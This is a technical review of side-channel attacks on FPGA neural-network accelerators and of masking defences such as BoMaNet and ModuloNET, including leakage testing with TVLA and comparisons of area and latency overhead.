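*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method. Meyers's method calculates hundreds of statistics about a trace and selects the most useful. Lomet's team instead used principal component analysis, a standard technique that compresses each trace to a few numbers while keeping most of the variation. They measured a 940-fold speedup in preparing an attack and a 110-fold speedup in carrying it out.

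The victim was a five-layer CNN for MNIST on a PYNQ-Z2, in eight versions that combined four foldings with 4-bit or 6-bit precision. The attacker knew the network and the list of possible versions, but not the inputs. Accuracy was above 95 percent with a single trace and perfect when the attacker averaged four traces.

This was in some ways a harder test than Meyers's, because every layer was already processing a different image when the recording began, and the board's processor was running Linux, which added noise. But the training and test traces came from the same board, so the experiment does not show whether the method transfers to another board.

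Hardware settings are less valuable to a thief than weights, but Lomet and colleagues point out that most published attacks on weights assume the attacker already knows the settings. Encrypting the design may not keep them secret. Lomet's and Etim's teams both cite an attack that used electromagnetic measurements to work out how AMD's encrypted commercial accelerator divides and schedules its work.

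### Do strangers share FPGAs yet?

According to Etim and colleagues, Amazon still does not put two customers on one FPGA, even on F2, which became generally available in December 2024. Moini and colleagues noted the same about F1 in 2020, so the 2023 defence paper that describes F1 as shared is probably mistaken.

Academic groups have built systems for sharing FPGAs, and Etim and colleagues say that cloud providers are exploring the idea because it would make better use of expensive chips. They present their results as a warning about sharing FPGAs in the cloud.

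If sharing does arrive, providers could refuse to load circuits that look like sensors, though this would work better for some sensors than for others. Meyers says attacks using ring oscillators are easier to detect and prevent in the cloud. Lomet and colleagues say existing tools guard against these attacks, but they consider TDCs, and attacks that misuse ordinary arithmetic circuits as sensors, much harder to stop. Moini's team ran a TDC on F1, so Amazon's checks evidently did not block it at the time. The speech experiments used a newer type, the routing delay sensor, which Meyers describes as harder to detect than a TDC. In a direct comparison, 71 percent of the words recovered with the routing delay sensor were recognizable, compared with 60 percent for the TDC.

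A provider that cannot recognize every sensor would have to rely on the signal being too weak or too confusing to use. The laboratory results do not show whether it would be. In most experiments, the victim's circuit cued the sensor to start recording, or the two started together. A real attacker sharing the chip would have to find the right moment from the trace or from other activity on the chip. Several teams point out that the voltage visibly drops when a network starts running. This would help the attacker, but the drop would be harder to spot while other customers' circuits were active. According to Etim and colleagues, none of the closely related studies tested an attack with additional users on the chip.

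Clock speed is another difference. Etim and colleagues say that cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz, but they slowed their own victim to 25 MHz. The image and speech experiments in Meyers's thesis used 50 MHz. Moini's accelerator ran at 120 MHz on Amazon's F1 with Amazon's control circuitry active, but the attack recovered only the outline of a digit and required averaging many runs.

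The attacks on folding look the most practical under these conditions. They worked at 100 MHz, and the attacker only has to choose from a limited list. The folding also stays the same between runs, so the attacker can average traces even when the victim's inputs keep changing. Averaging is much harder for private images, because each may pass through the chip only once.

An FPGA can be attacked even if it isn't shared in the cloud, for instance through a sensor hidden in a purchased circuit block. Someone who can get close to a device can also use a probe, as Wei's and Liu's teams did. Liu and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for edge devices, which process data where it is collected instead of sending it to a data centre, and so can be within an attacker's reach.

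## How does masking work, and why is it harder for neural networks than for ciphers?

Correlation power analysis works because an attacker who knows the input can guess a weight and calculate what the circuit's registers would then hold. Masking prevents that calculation by mixing every sensitive value with secret random numbers that the chip generates. The power draw still depends on what the registers hold, but the attacker can no longer predict their contents.

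### Two ways to split a value

Boolean masking splits a value x into two random shares so that

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂

where ⊕ is XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The chip picks x₁ at random and calculates x₂ = x ⊕ x₁. If x₁ is a fair coin toss, x₂ is one too, whatever x is. Longer numbers work the same way, bit by bit.

Arithmetic masking uses addition instead:

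x = x₁ + x₂ mod 2ᵏ

"Mod 2ᵏ" means the circuit keeps only the last k bits of the sum, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With eight bits, the chip could split 100 into 200 and 156, because 200 + 156 = 356 and 356 − 256 = 100. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255.

The chip needs fresh random numbers each time it splits a value. If x₁ never changed, x₂ would depend only on x, and the attack would work again. This is why the masked engine built by Dubey and colleagues lost its protection when they switched off its random-number generator.

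### A one-bit example

Suppose a chip stores one secret bit as two Boolean shares, and its power draw equals the total number of ones in them.

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Number of ones | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |

A first-order attack compares averages, and the average is 1 whether the secret is 0 or 1, so the attack can't distinguish the two however many traces it uses. But the signal varies when the secret is 0 and stays constant when it is 1. A second-order attack detects this difference by subtracting the mean from each measurement and squaring the result. Dubey and colleagues' second-order attack on their own masked engine succeeded with about 3,700 traces, although a first-order attack had failed with 100,000.

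If the chip handles the two shares at different moments, the attacker can combine the measurements from both moments. The two measurements fall on the same side of their averages when the shares are equal and on opposite sides when the shares differ.

The example has no noise, and without noise masking would be almost useless. A single reading of 1 would show that the secret is 1, and a reading of 0 or 2 would show that it is 0. Noise blurs individual readings, so the attacker has to estimate the variance from many traces. *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* gives two conditions for masking to work. Each measurement must depend on only a few of the shares (ideally one) or on a simple sum of their separate effects, and the noise must be large enough. When both conditions hold, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares,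 while the size of the circuit grows roughly with the square of that number.

### The probing model

Before building a masked circuit, designers usually check it against the attacker described in *Private Circuits*, by Ishai, Sahai and Wagner. This attacker places metal needles on the chip's wires and can read up to t wires in each clock cycle. The circuit is secure if someone who doesn't know the secret could produce fake readings with exactly the same statistics, because the real readings then contain no information about the secret.

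A circuit's security order is the number of wires an attacker can read without learning anything. A circuit of order d needs at least d + 1 shares per value, because an attacker who reads d wires could read every share if there were only d. Two shares can therefore give at most first-order security.

Unlike a needle, a power trace adds up the activity of the whole chip. But theorists have since linked the number of needles in this model to the order of the power attack that a circuit resists, as *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016) explains.

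Some operations are easy to mask. To XOR two masked values, the circuit XORs their first shares and their second shares separately. To invert a bit, it inverts one share. AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, is harder because every share of x has to meet every share of y:

xy = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

The circuit must reduce these four products to two output shares without exposing anything on the way. Combining the first two products directly would give x₁(y₁ ⊕ y₂), which is x₁y, and that equals the secret y whenever x₁ is 1. Combining the middle two is also unsafe, because the result is always 0 when x and y are both 0. Ishai and colleagues solved this with a fresh random bit r. With two shares, their method gives

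z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ r

z₂ = x₂y₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ x₁y₂) ⊕ x₂y₁)

The brackets matter. As long as the circuit adds r first, no single wire carries anything that depends on x or y.

### How glitches break a design that is secure on paper

Software can compute in the order the brackets set, but a hardware circuit doesn't enforce that order between clock ticks. Signals travel along paths of different lengths, and a gate reacts to each one as it arrives, so its output may flip several times before it settles. These brief unwanted changes are called glitches.

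The early security proofs assumed that every wire switches at most once per clock cycle. Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005), in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, tested this assumption on a masked AND gate with five inputs. When the inputs changed simultaneously, the gate's average energy use across all 1,024 possible transitions was the same whether the unmasked result was 0 or 1. The averages differed when inputs arrived at different times, and a first-order attack then succeeded in simulation.

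In *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald later confirmed the problem on a custom chip with one unprotected and two masked versions of the AES cipher. They extracted the key from the unprotected version's main register with 120,000 measurements, while attacks on the masked registers failed even with a million. But the masked S-boxes, the nonlinear part of the cipher, leaked through glitches in their logic gates, and a first-order attack on those gates recovered the key. One of the masked designs had a published proof that every intermediate value was independent of the input, but the proof covered only the algorithm, not the glitches that occur in hardware.

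*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) describes how this can happen in a neural-network accelerator. The accelerator uses Elena Trichina's masked AND gate, which also adds a random bit before the products. If the random bit arrives late, one of the XOR gates briefly outputs x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂, the unsafe combination from above. Flip-flops in front of the XOR gates prevent this by making the signals arrive together.

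Faust and colleagues changed the probing model to account for glitches. In their version, a needle on the output of a block of logic reveals all the block's inputs, because a glitch could reveal any combination of them. The two-share formula for z₂ is not secure in this model if the circuit calculates it in one step, since a single needle would reveal both shares of x and both shares of y. Only a register prevents a needle from revealing values further back in the circuit, because a register passes on one settled value per clock tick. The model can also include the change from one value to the next in a register and interference between neighbouring wires.

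### Domain-oriented masking

Gross and colleagues designed an AND gate for these conditions. They call the method domain-oriented masking, because it assigns each share to a "domain" and controls what passes between domains. With two shares, domain 1 contains x₁ and y₁, and domain 2 contains x₂ and y₂. The gate works in three steps:

1. It calculates the four products. Two of them, x₁y₁ and x₂y₂, stay within a domain. The other two mix shares from both domains, which is safe so far because each contains only one share of x and one of y.
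2. It XORs both mixed products with the same fresh random bit r, and stores the results in registers.
3. After the next clock tick, it combines one stored result with each of the products that stayed within a domain.

Here is an example with x = 1 and y = 1. The chip has split x into 0 and 1 and y into 1 and 0, and the random bit r is 1.

| Product | Value | After adding r | Output share |
|---|---|---|---|
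| x₁y₁ | 0 | | z₁ |
| x₁y₂ | 0 | 1 | z₁ |
| x₂y₁ | 1 | 0 | z₂ |
| x₂y₂ | 0 | | z₂ |

So z₁ = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and z₂ = 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Their XOR is 1, the correct answer. The random bit appears in both output shares and cancels out.

With the register in place, an attacker who probes z₁ can read x₁, y₁ and the stored value x₁y₂ ⊕ r. The stored value looks like a random bit to anyone who doesn't know r, so the attacker still has only one share of each secret. Without the register, the attacker would also read y₂ and r, and could combine y₁ and y₂ to recover y.

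The first-order gate uses one random bit and adds one clock cycle of delay. For security order d, the gate needs (d + 1)² products and d(d + 1)/2 random bits, which is three bits for second order and six for third. An earlier glitch-resistant method used (d + 1)² random bits, or four for first order.

The gate also requires the shares of x to be independent of the shares of y. If a circuit used the gate to multiply x by itself with the same shares, the mixed product x₁x₂ would contain both shares of x.

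A circuit built from secure gates can still be insecure, because a value that reappears in several places can give extra information to an attacker with several needles. According to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, nobody had formally proved that domain-oriented masking and similar methods were secure at every order, or established when their gates were safe to combine. Faust and colleagues report that some of these methods had flaws as the number of shares increased. Researchers have since developed gates that are provably safe to combine, but these need many random bits and a lot of chip area at higher orders. In *Domain-Oriented Masking Revisited*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed how the older gates combine and used them to build a smaller masked AES.

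### Why neural networks are awkward

Most of AES consists of operations like XOR, which a circuit can apply to each share separately. The main exception is the S-box, which processes only eight bits at a time. Gross and colleagues needed 18 random bits for each first-order masked S-box. One encryption with a 128-bit key uses an S-box 200 times, including for preparing the round keys, so it needs 3,600 random bits.

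A neural network alternates between two kinds of operation that suit different kinds of shares. Weighted sums suit arithmetic shares. If each input xᵢ is split into two shares, the circuit can calculate one weighted sum from the first shares and another from the second shares, and the two results add up to the weighted sum of the original inputs.

Splitting only the inputs still protects the weights, because an attacker needs to know a sum's inputs to test guesses about its weights, and the inputs to both sums are now random. If the designer also splits the weights, every multiplication needs four partial products, as the AND gate does.

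#### The sign bit

Arithmetic masking depends on numbers wrapping around, which ordinary network arithmetic is supposed to avoid. Dubey and colleagues ran into this conflict when they designed the masked adder tree for MaskedNet. They split each pixel a, a number from 0 to 255, into a random number r and the difference a − r, which can be negative because it doesn't wrap around. This difference is positive about 75 percent of the time for pixels in the brighter half of the range and about 25 percent of the time for those in the darker half. Its sign therefore leaks information about the pixel, and adding r instead of subtracting it has a similar problem. The team kept the ordinary integers and protected the sign bit with logic designed to draw constant power.

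Wrap-around arithmetic removes this leak, but the numbers must have enough bits to hold the final sum. A neuron that adds or subtracts 784 pixels can produce sums from −199,920 to 199,920, which take 19 bits to store. Each 8-bit pixel would then need a 19-bit random share.

#### Sign, ReLU and maximum

The network then applies an activation function to the sum. In a binarized network, the result depends only on whether the sum is positive, and computing ReLU also requires the sign. The sign is the top bit of the number, so a circuit that uses Boolean shares already has shares of it. To apply ReLU, the circuit can use masked AND gates to combine the inverted sign bit with each of the other bits, which turns negative numbers into zero.

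With arithmetic shares, the sign depends on both shares. In signed 8-bit numbers, 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so the top bit gives the sign. The shares 20 and 30 both have a top bit of 0, and so does their sum, 50. The shares 100 and 100 also have top bits of 0, but their sum is 200, which stands for −56 and has a top bit of 1 because the lower bits carry into it. To find the sign, the circuit has to work out the carries without ever computing the unmasked sum.

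MaskedNet computes the sign from the shares with a chain of lookup tables, one for each bit. Each table takes one bit from each share and the masked carry from the previous table, and produces a new carry masked with a fresh random bit. The last carry gives the sign as two Boolean shares.

The output layer has to find the largest of ten scores, and Dubey and colleagues reduced this to the same problem. To check whether a is at least as large as b, the circuit rearranges the shares:

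a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂ is the same as (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

Each bracket contains only one share of a and one of b, so the circuit can calculate it safely. The circuit then uses the masked carry chain to find the sign of the total.

#### Converting back

The next layer adds numbers again, so a network that uses arithmetic shares for its sums must convert the Boolean shares back. It can't just reinterpret them. The Boolean shares 1 and 1 stand for 0, but adding them gives 2. For a single bit, the correct formula is

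x = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and the last term multiplies the two shares of the same secret, which a masked circuit must never do openly. Louis Goubin published conversions in both directions in 2001, for first-order security, and other researchers later extended them to higher orders.

Conversions can introduce new leaks. In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt a masked accelerator from its published description. Using VERICA, a program that checks masked circuits, they found that the accelerator's hardware version of Goubin's conversion leaked when it moved sensitive values in and out of memory. They fixed the leak with a small change to the design.

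#### Building adders from gates

A designer can avoid conversions by using Boolean shares throughout, as BoMaNet does. Addition then becomes the expensive part. To add two bits a and b and an incoming carry c, a circuit calculates

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

new carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

The sum bit is easy to mask because it uses only XOR, but the carry needs three masked AND gates. BoMaNet's 20-bit adder therefore needs nearly 60 of these gates, each with its own random bit, whereas arithmetic masking would need two ordinary additions. The first layer of its network has 784 inputs and 1,010 neurons, so it needs about 790,000 additions and more than 45 million random bits per image, compared with 3,600 for the AES encryption. The carries also have to pass from bit to bit through registers, so each addition takes many clock cycles, although the circuit can work on several additions at once.

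### Testing for leakage

Designers usually check a finished chip with a statistical test called TVLA (test vector leakage assessment). Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2011) proposed the original method in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* so that a laboratory could evaluate a device without trying every known attack. They tested AES designs within six hours each.

In its most common form, the test compares two groups of traces. For a neural network, the chip could process the same image every time in group A and a new random image every time in group B. If masking works, the average power should be the same in both groups at every moment. The tester mixes the two kinds of run so that a gradual change in temperature affects both groups equally, and then calculates Welch's t-statistic for each point in time:

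t = (X̄_A − X̄_B) / √( S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B )

X̄ is the average measurement in a group, S is the standard deviation and N is the number of traces. The top of the fraction is the difference between the group averages, and the bottom is the difference that chance alone would typically produce.

The usual threshold for t is ±4.5, which Mehta and colleagues equate with 99.999 percent confidence that the difference is real. But a trace can have many thousands of points, so a few may cross the threshold by chance. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) therefore fail a device only if t crosses the threshold at the same moment in two independent sets of traces. Goodwill and colleagues also require the difference to have the same sign both times.

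The test doesn't require a leakage model or a guess about the secret. A failed test shows that the power draw depends on the data, but not that anyone could use this to recover a weight.

A pass is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.5 units and the standard deviation is 10. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 3.5 and the device passes, but with 20,000, t is 5 and it fails. A pass with a million traces is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker who can collect ten million. The result also applies only to the tested inputs, equipment and operating conditions, so a better probe or a hotter chip could change it.

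The test also covers only one order of leakage at a time. The one-bit example would pass the first-order test with any number of traces, because its averages are identical. To check for second-order leakage, the tester subtracts the average from each measurement, squares the result, and applies the same formula. The averages are then 1 for a secret of 0 and 0 for a secret of 1, so the leak shows up. Schneider and Moradi (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, worked out how to run these higher-order tests reliably, including those that combine different points in time in a trace.

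Even at the right order, the test does not measure how hard an attack would be. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, describes a realistic masked design that looks very safe in the test but is easy to break. He recommends using the test to find a design's security order, as one part of a wider evaluation that also covers how much noise protects the shares.

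## What have masked accelerators achieved, and what do they cost?

Most of the published masked accelerators for FPGAs come from one group at North Carolina State University, which includes Anuj Dubey and Aydin Aysu. Each new design fixed a weakness of an earlier one. In the researchers' own tests, the later designs showed no first-order leakage of the weights with a million traces or more. Masking multiplied the product of circuit area and running time by about 2.5 to 6. All the networks were small, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew their structure.

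### MaskedNet leaves one bit unmasked

MaskedNet sends its two sets of arithmetic shares through a parallel adder tree, one after the other. A chain of lookup tables then finds the sign of each total. This takes 19 clock cycles, but the chain can start on a new neuron every cycle because each table is followed by a flip-flop.

The weak point is the sign bit of the shares. Dubey and colleagues tried to hide this bit instead of masking it. They used wave dynamic differential logic, a type of circuit in which every gate has a partner that produces the opposite output. Both outputs start each calculation at 0 and exactly one then switches to 1, so the power draw should be the same whatever the data.

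In practice, the two halves of such a circuit are hard to balance exactly. When the researchers sorted 40,000 traces by the true value of the sign bit, the two groups differed with 99.99 percent confidence. The hidden bit therefore still leaks, though detecting this leak is not the same as recovering a weight. The activation function is an easier target, since the second-order attack on it needed less than a tenth as many traces.

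According to the paper's abstract, masking multiplies latency by 2.8 and area by 2.3. The detailed results match the area figure if area is the sum of lookup tables and flip-flops, but latency rises from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, also a factor of 2.3. Most of the added latency comes from sending the two sets of shares through the tree one after the other.

### BoMaNet masks everything

BoMaNet removes the weak point by building the whole network from masked Boolean gates. Dubey and colleagues describe it as the first fully masked neural-network accelerator. Its underlying engine is much smaller and slower than MaskedNet's, with a single adder that handles one weighted input per clock cycle. Without masking, it takes about 2.85 million cycles per image.

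A masked addition takes 100 cycles, and storing the result takes one more. A neuron can't add its next input until the previous sum is ready, so a neuron with 784 inputs would need 79,184 cycles instead of 784. The accelerator avoids this delay by rotating through 101 neurons. When the adder returns to the first neuron, that neuron's previous sum has just been stored. The hidden layers therefore have 1,010 neurons each, a multiple of 101. The output layer has only ten neurons, too few to keep the adder busy, which contributes to the 3.5 percent increase in latency.

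The rotation saves time but takes up a lot of space, because the circuit has to store 101 running sums. Lookup tables increased from 1,833 to 9,833 and flip-flops from 1,125 to 7,624, a 5.9-fold increase in their combined number. About two thirds of the extra lookup tables are in the rotation circuitry, and only 12 percent are in the masked adder itself.

The slow engine also made testing difficult. Each inference took 122 milliseconds, and each trace contained about 15 million measurements. Recording two million traces took a week and produced 28 terabytes of data, and calculating one set of t-values took another three days. Dubey and colleagues estimate that recording 100 million traces, a number used in evaluations of masked AES, would have taken about a year.

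The t-values stayed within the threshold of ±4.5 except at the beginning, when the chip loads the unmasked pixels. Dubey and colleagues argue that this leakage doesn't expose the weights, the only secret they set out to protect. It could still matter to users, since Wei's and Moini's teams reconstructed images from the first layer's power draw.

The researchers found no second-order leakage from the whole engine with a million traces, although two shares cannot give second-order security. They then tested 32 copies of the masked AND gate at a lower clock speed. With 500,000 traces, they found obvious second-order leakage but still no first-order leakage. The whole engine had evidently passed the second-order test only because the measurements were too noisy or too few.

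Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues later improved on BoMaNet's approach in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021). They compared different adders and measured overheads of 4.7 to 5.4 times in area-delay product. They also shuffled the order of operations to make second-order attacks harder.

### ModuloNET changes the network's arithmetic

A masked cipher must still follow the standard that defines it, but a neural network can be trained to work with different arithmetic. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) uses this freedom to reduce the overhead of masking.

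ModuloNET calculates all its sums modulo 2¹⁵, or 32,768. This avoids the sign leak and lets the circuit mask sums with cheap arithmetic shares. The network needed three changes to make this work:

- **Activation.** Negative sums wrap around to the upper half of the range, so −5 becomes 32,763. The activation function therefore checks whether the sum is below 16,384 instead of whether it is positive.
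- **Normalization.** Networks often rescale a sum y to ψy + φ, where training sets the constants ψ and φ. A binarized network only needs to know whether the result is negative. If ψ is positive, ψy + φ ≥ 0 is the same as y + φ/ψ ≥ 0. The researchers therefore kept ψ positive during training and added φ/ψ to the bias.
- **Output.** A negative score would look very large after wrapping around. The circuit first looks for the highest score below 16,384 and considers the others only if there isn't one.

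The modulus has to be large enough that different sums don't get confused. On MNIST, the error rate was 35.9 percent with a modulus of 2¹³, 1.5 percent with 2¹⁴ and 1.23 percent with 2¹⁵. The worst possible sum of 784 pixels would need more than 15 bits, but real digits rarely produce such extreme sums. The right modulus therefore depends on the data, and inputs very different from those used to choose it could produce sums that wrap around too far, causing the network to make mistakes.

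In software tests with networks larger than those built in hardware, accuracy fell from 99.04 to 98.77 percent on MNIST and from 88.60 to 87.83 percent on CIFAR-10.

Dubey and colleagues estimate that a 15-bit adder with Boolean masking needs 716 lookup tables, 788 flip-flops and 45 random bits per cycle. With arithmetic masking, it needs only a second ordinary adder of 5 to 10 lookup tables, and 15 random bits per cycle.

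The savings for the whole accelerator are smaller because it also has to convert between the two types of shares and use Boolean gates to mask the activation function and output layer. ModuloNET has 42.6 percent fewer lookup tables and 34.2 percent fewer flip-flops than BoMaNet, but still 3.1 times as many lookup tables and 4.5 times as many flip-flops as the unmasked version. It also uses more random bits in total, 96 per cycle compared with BoMaNet's 73.

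Dubey and colleagues also masked a small convolutional network, which used 1.9 times as many lookup tables and 4.1 times as many flip-flops as the unmasked version. The masked circuit is only slightly larger than the one for the fully connected network. The ratios are lower than for that network mainly because the unmasked convolutional circuit was already larger. It needs extra logic to read pixels in the right order, and this logic handles no secrets.

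#### Proofs and tests

ModuloNET has stronger theoretical support than the earlier designs because Dubey and colleagues give proofs for its main building blocks in the probing model that accounts for glitches. In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, a 2023 overview of the group's work, Dubey and Aysu explain two limits of the proof for weighted sums. It assumes that the attacker can't probe the circuit that creates the shares, and the weights remain unmasked.

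An ordinary DPA attack can't exploit unmasked weights if every value they are combined with is random. But in a template attack, the attacker first studies a similar device and might then recognize a weight directly from the power the chip draws when handling it. ModuloNET's threat model excludes such attacks. The usual leakage test would not detect this problem, because it compares fixed inputs with random ones and the chip uses the same weights for both.

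The researchers measured a smaller network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer instead of 1,024, because they had slowed the clock to 1.5 MHz for precision and the full network would have taken almost two seconds per image. They found no first-order leakage with a million traces in each group, or with ten million traces of a short, randomly chosen part of the computation. They argue that the smaller network is representative because the circuit processes one neuron at a time and repeats the same steps. That seems reasonable for first-order leakage in the arithmetic, but they did not measure the full-size design.

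These tests took place under normal operating conditions, and Mehta and colleagues later studied how heat can make masked neural networks leak.

An attacker might also try to steal a network without power measurements, by submitting inputs and analysing the outputs. Dubey and colleagues cite one such attack that needs at least 2^21.5 queries, or about three million, for a network with layers of 784, 128 and 10 nodes. They argue that masking makes the side-channel attack about as difficult as this one. Their evidence supports this up to the number of traces they tested, but does not show how many traces a successful attack would need.

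### A coprocessor that can run different networks

The designs so far are circuits for a particular arrangement of layers. In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues combined masked hardware with a small processor so that a programmer could change the network without redesigning the circuit. The processor uses RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions, to which they added five instructions that control a masked coprocessor. They also wrote a library for using the coprocessor from the C language.

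The programmer can turn masking on or off for each layer, which is useful when some layers come from a public network and only the others contain secret weights. The coprocessor has two accumulators, which add up weighted inputs. Each accumulator handles one share of a masked layer. If the layer is unmasked, they split the inputs between them and finish in about half the time.

Sharing the circuitry this way creates a new risk. An unmasked layer uses an adder to combine the results of the two accumulators, but doing so during a masked layer would reveal the secret sum. The coprocessor therefore sends zeros to the adder when masking is on, and registers prevent a late control signal from briefly letting the real values through.

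Dubey and colleagues tested a network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs. An attack on the unmasked version succeeded after 6,000 traces, while the same attack on the masked version failed with a million. They also ran leakage tests with individual layers unmasked. Only those layers and the loading of the input pixels, which had also leaked in BoMaNet, showed leakage, so unmasking one layer did not visibly weaken the others.

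It is less clear when leaving secret layers unmasked would be safe. The coprocessor paper compares this to proposals for masking only the first and last rounds of AES, the rounds most vulnerable to power analysis. An attacker who can't recover the first layer also doesn't know the inputs to the second. But the ModuloNET paper argues for masking every layer, because newer attacks on ciphers can target steps deeper in the computation.

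The coprocessor is nearly as fast as the fixed circuits. Dubey and colleagues estimated how long several masked designs would take to run the same network, with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs. ModuloNET would need about 410,000 clock cycles, BoMaNet 420,000 and the coprocessor 467,000. Masked software on an ordinary microcontroller would need 19.7 million, but it can run on existing devices. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues used masked software for small embedded systems in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022).

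The group has also had a version of the coprocessor manufactured as a custom chip in an older 130-nanometre process. The chips arrived shortly before Dubey and Aysu submitted their overview, so it describes the layout but includes no measurements of the chips.

### Fixed-point numbers and custom silicon

Binarized networks are convenient to mask because multiplying by a one-bit weight only keeps or reverses a sign. The coprocessor paper outlines how to extend the method to 8-bit weights, with masked circuits for ReLU and pooling. A separate FPGA accelerator from 2023 uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point.

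Fixed-point multiplication produces extra digits, and the circuit has to drop some of them. This is easy with ordinary numbers but can cause large errors with shares. For example, 100 can be split into the 8-bit shares 200 and 156. If the circuit drops the last four bits of each, the shares become 12 and 9, which add up to 21, while dropping four bits from 100 gives 6. The error occurs because dropping the bits loses the wrap-around that made the original shares add up to 100.

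The fixed-point accelerator uses an existing arithmetic masking scheme, modified to prevent incorrect results. Its individual modules are secure in the glitch-extended probing model, and a test with two million measurements detected no leakage. The accelerator was up to 38 times faster than masked software and had about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked hardware. This speed makes it more practical, but comparisons with other masked designs don't measure the overhead of masking itself.

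Masking also works on custom chips. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes a chip made in a 28-nanometre process. A threshold implementation divides each calculation into parts, none of which receives all the shares of a secret, so a glitch inside one part can't combine them all. The original form of this method typically needs three shares for a first-order masked AND gate, whereas domain-oriented masking needs two.

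The chip is not an FPGA, so its overheads are not directly comparable with the others. Masking increased its area by 64 percent and its energy use by a factor of 5.5. The researchers report security beyond two million traces. The design protects users' inputs as well as the weights, including against horizontal power analysis, which combines measurements from many moments in a single trace. BoMaNet explicitly left input privacy out of scope.

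### Comparing the costs

The first table shows what each design protects:

| Design | Platform | Network | Number format | What is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Kintex-7 FPGA | 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 | Binarized | Everything except the sign bit of the shares |
| BoMaNet | Spartan-6 FPGA | 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,010 | Binarized | Whole network |
| ModuloNET | Spartan-6 FPGA | 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 | Binarized, sums modulo 2¹⁵ | Whole network |
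| RISC-V coprocessor | Spartan-6 FPGA | Programmable, tested with two hidden layers of 64 | Binarized, sums modulo a power of 2 | Layers chosen by the programmer |
| Fixed-point accelerator | FPGA | Feed-forward | Fixed-point | Feed-forward inference |
| 28 nm chip | Custom chip | – | – | Weights and inputs |

"Whole network" here means all the calculations. As Dubey and Aysu point out, the stored weights need not be split into shares.

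The second table compares each masked design with its unmasked version. For the FPGA designs, "area" is the number of lookup tables plus flip-flops.

| Design | Area | Time | Area × time | Traces tested | Security order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.3× | 2.3× | 5.2× | 100,000 | First, except the sign bit |
| BoMaNet | 5.9× | 1.04× | 6.1× | 2 million | First |
| ModuloNET | 3.6× | 1.00× | 3.6× | 2 million | First |
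| ModuloNET, convolutional | 2.5× | 1.01× | 2.5× | 1 million | First |
| RISC-V coprocessor | – | 2.0× | – | 2 million | First |
| Fixed-point accelerator | – | – | – | 2 million | – |
| 28 nm chip | 1.64× | – | – | Over 2 million | – |

The time column depends heavily on which unmasked version the researchers used for comparison. ModuloNET and the coprocessor use much the same masking method, with a second accumulator for the second share. ModuloNET's unmasked version has only one accumulator, so masking adds area but almost no time. The coprocessor's unmasked mode uses both accumulators, so masking appears to double the time.

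Multiplying area by time makes the comparison fairer, but only if each design is compared with its own baseline. Dubey and colleagues calculate that the product is about 100 times higher for BoMaNet than for MaskedNet, and attribute the difference to masking every operation. But their figures for the unmasked engines already differ by a factor of almost 70. BoMaNet's engine adds one number at a time, so the whole circuit has to run for millions of cycles, even though only 10 of its 1,833 lookup tables belong to the adder. When each design is measured against its own baseline, BoMaNet's overhead is only about a fifth higher than MaskedNet's.

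Even this measure is rough. It counts a lookup table and a flip-flop as equal and ignores memory blocks, clock speed and energy use.

The trace counts are not fully comparable either. MaskedNet's 100,000 traces come from a specific attack, while most of the other figures come from general leakage tests. BoMaNet's test recorded about five measurements per clock cycle and ModuloNET's about 83, so ModuloNET's test could examine each cycle more closely, but on a much smaller network.

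In *Double Strike* (January 2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues listed masking among the state-of-the-art defences and noted that such defences increase inference time, energy use and the resources a design needs. *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* proposes making protection easier with a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers.

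### Small networks whose structure is no secret

The full-size network in ModuloNET has about 2.9 million one-bit weights, which take up about 0.36 megabytes. The binarized version of AlexNet, a network from 2012, needs about 20 times as much. The accelerator reuses the same masking circuits across layers, so adding layers makes each inference take longer but doesn't require more of these circuits. Dubey and colleagues expect on-chip memory to run out first, since the chip has to store all the weights. Larger networks would need external memory, and the traffic to and from it would also leak information.

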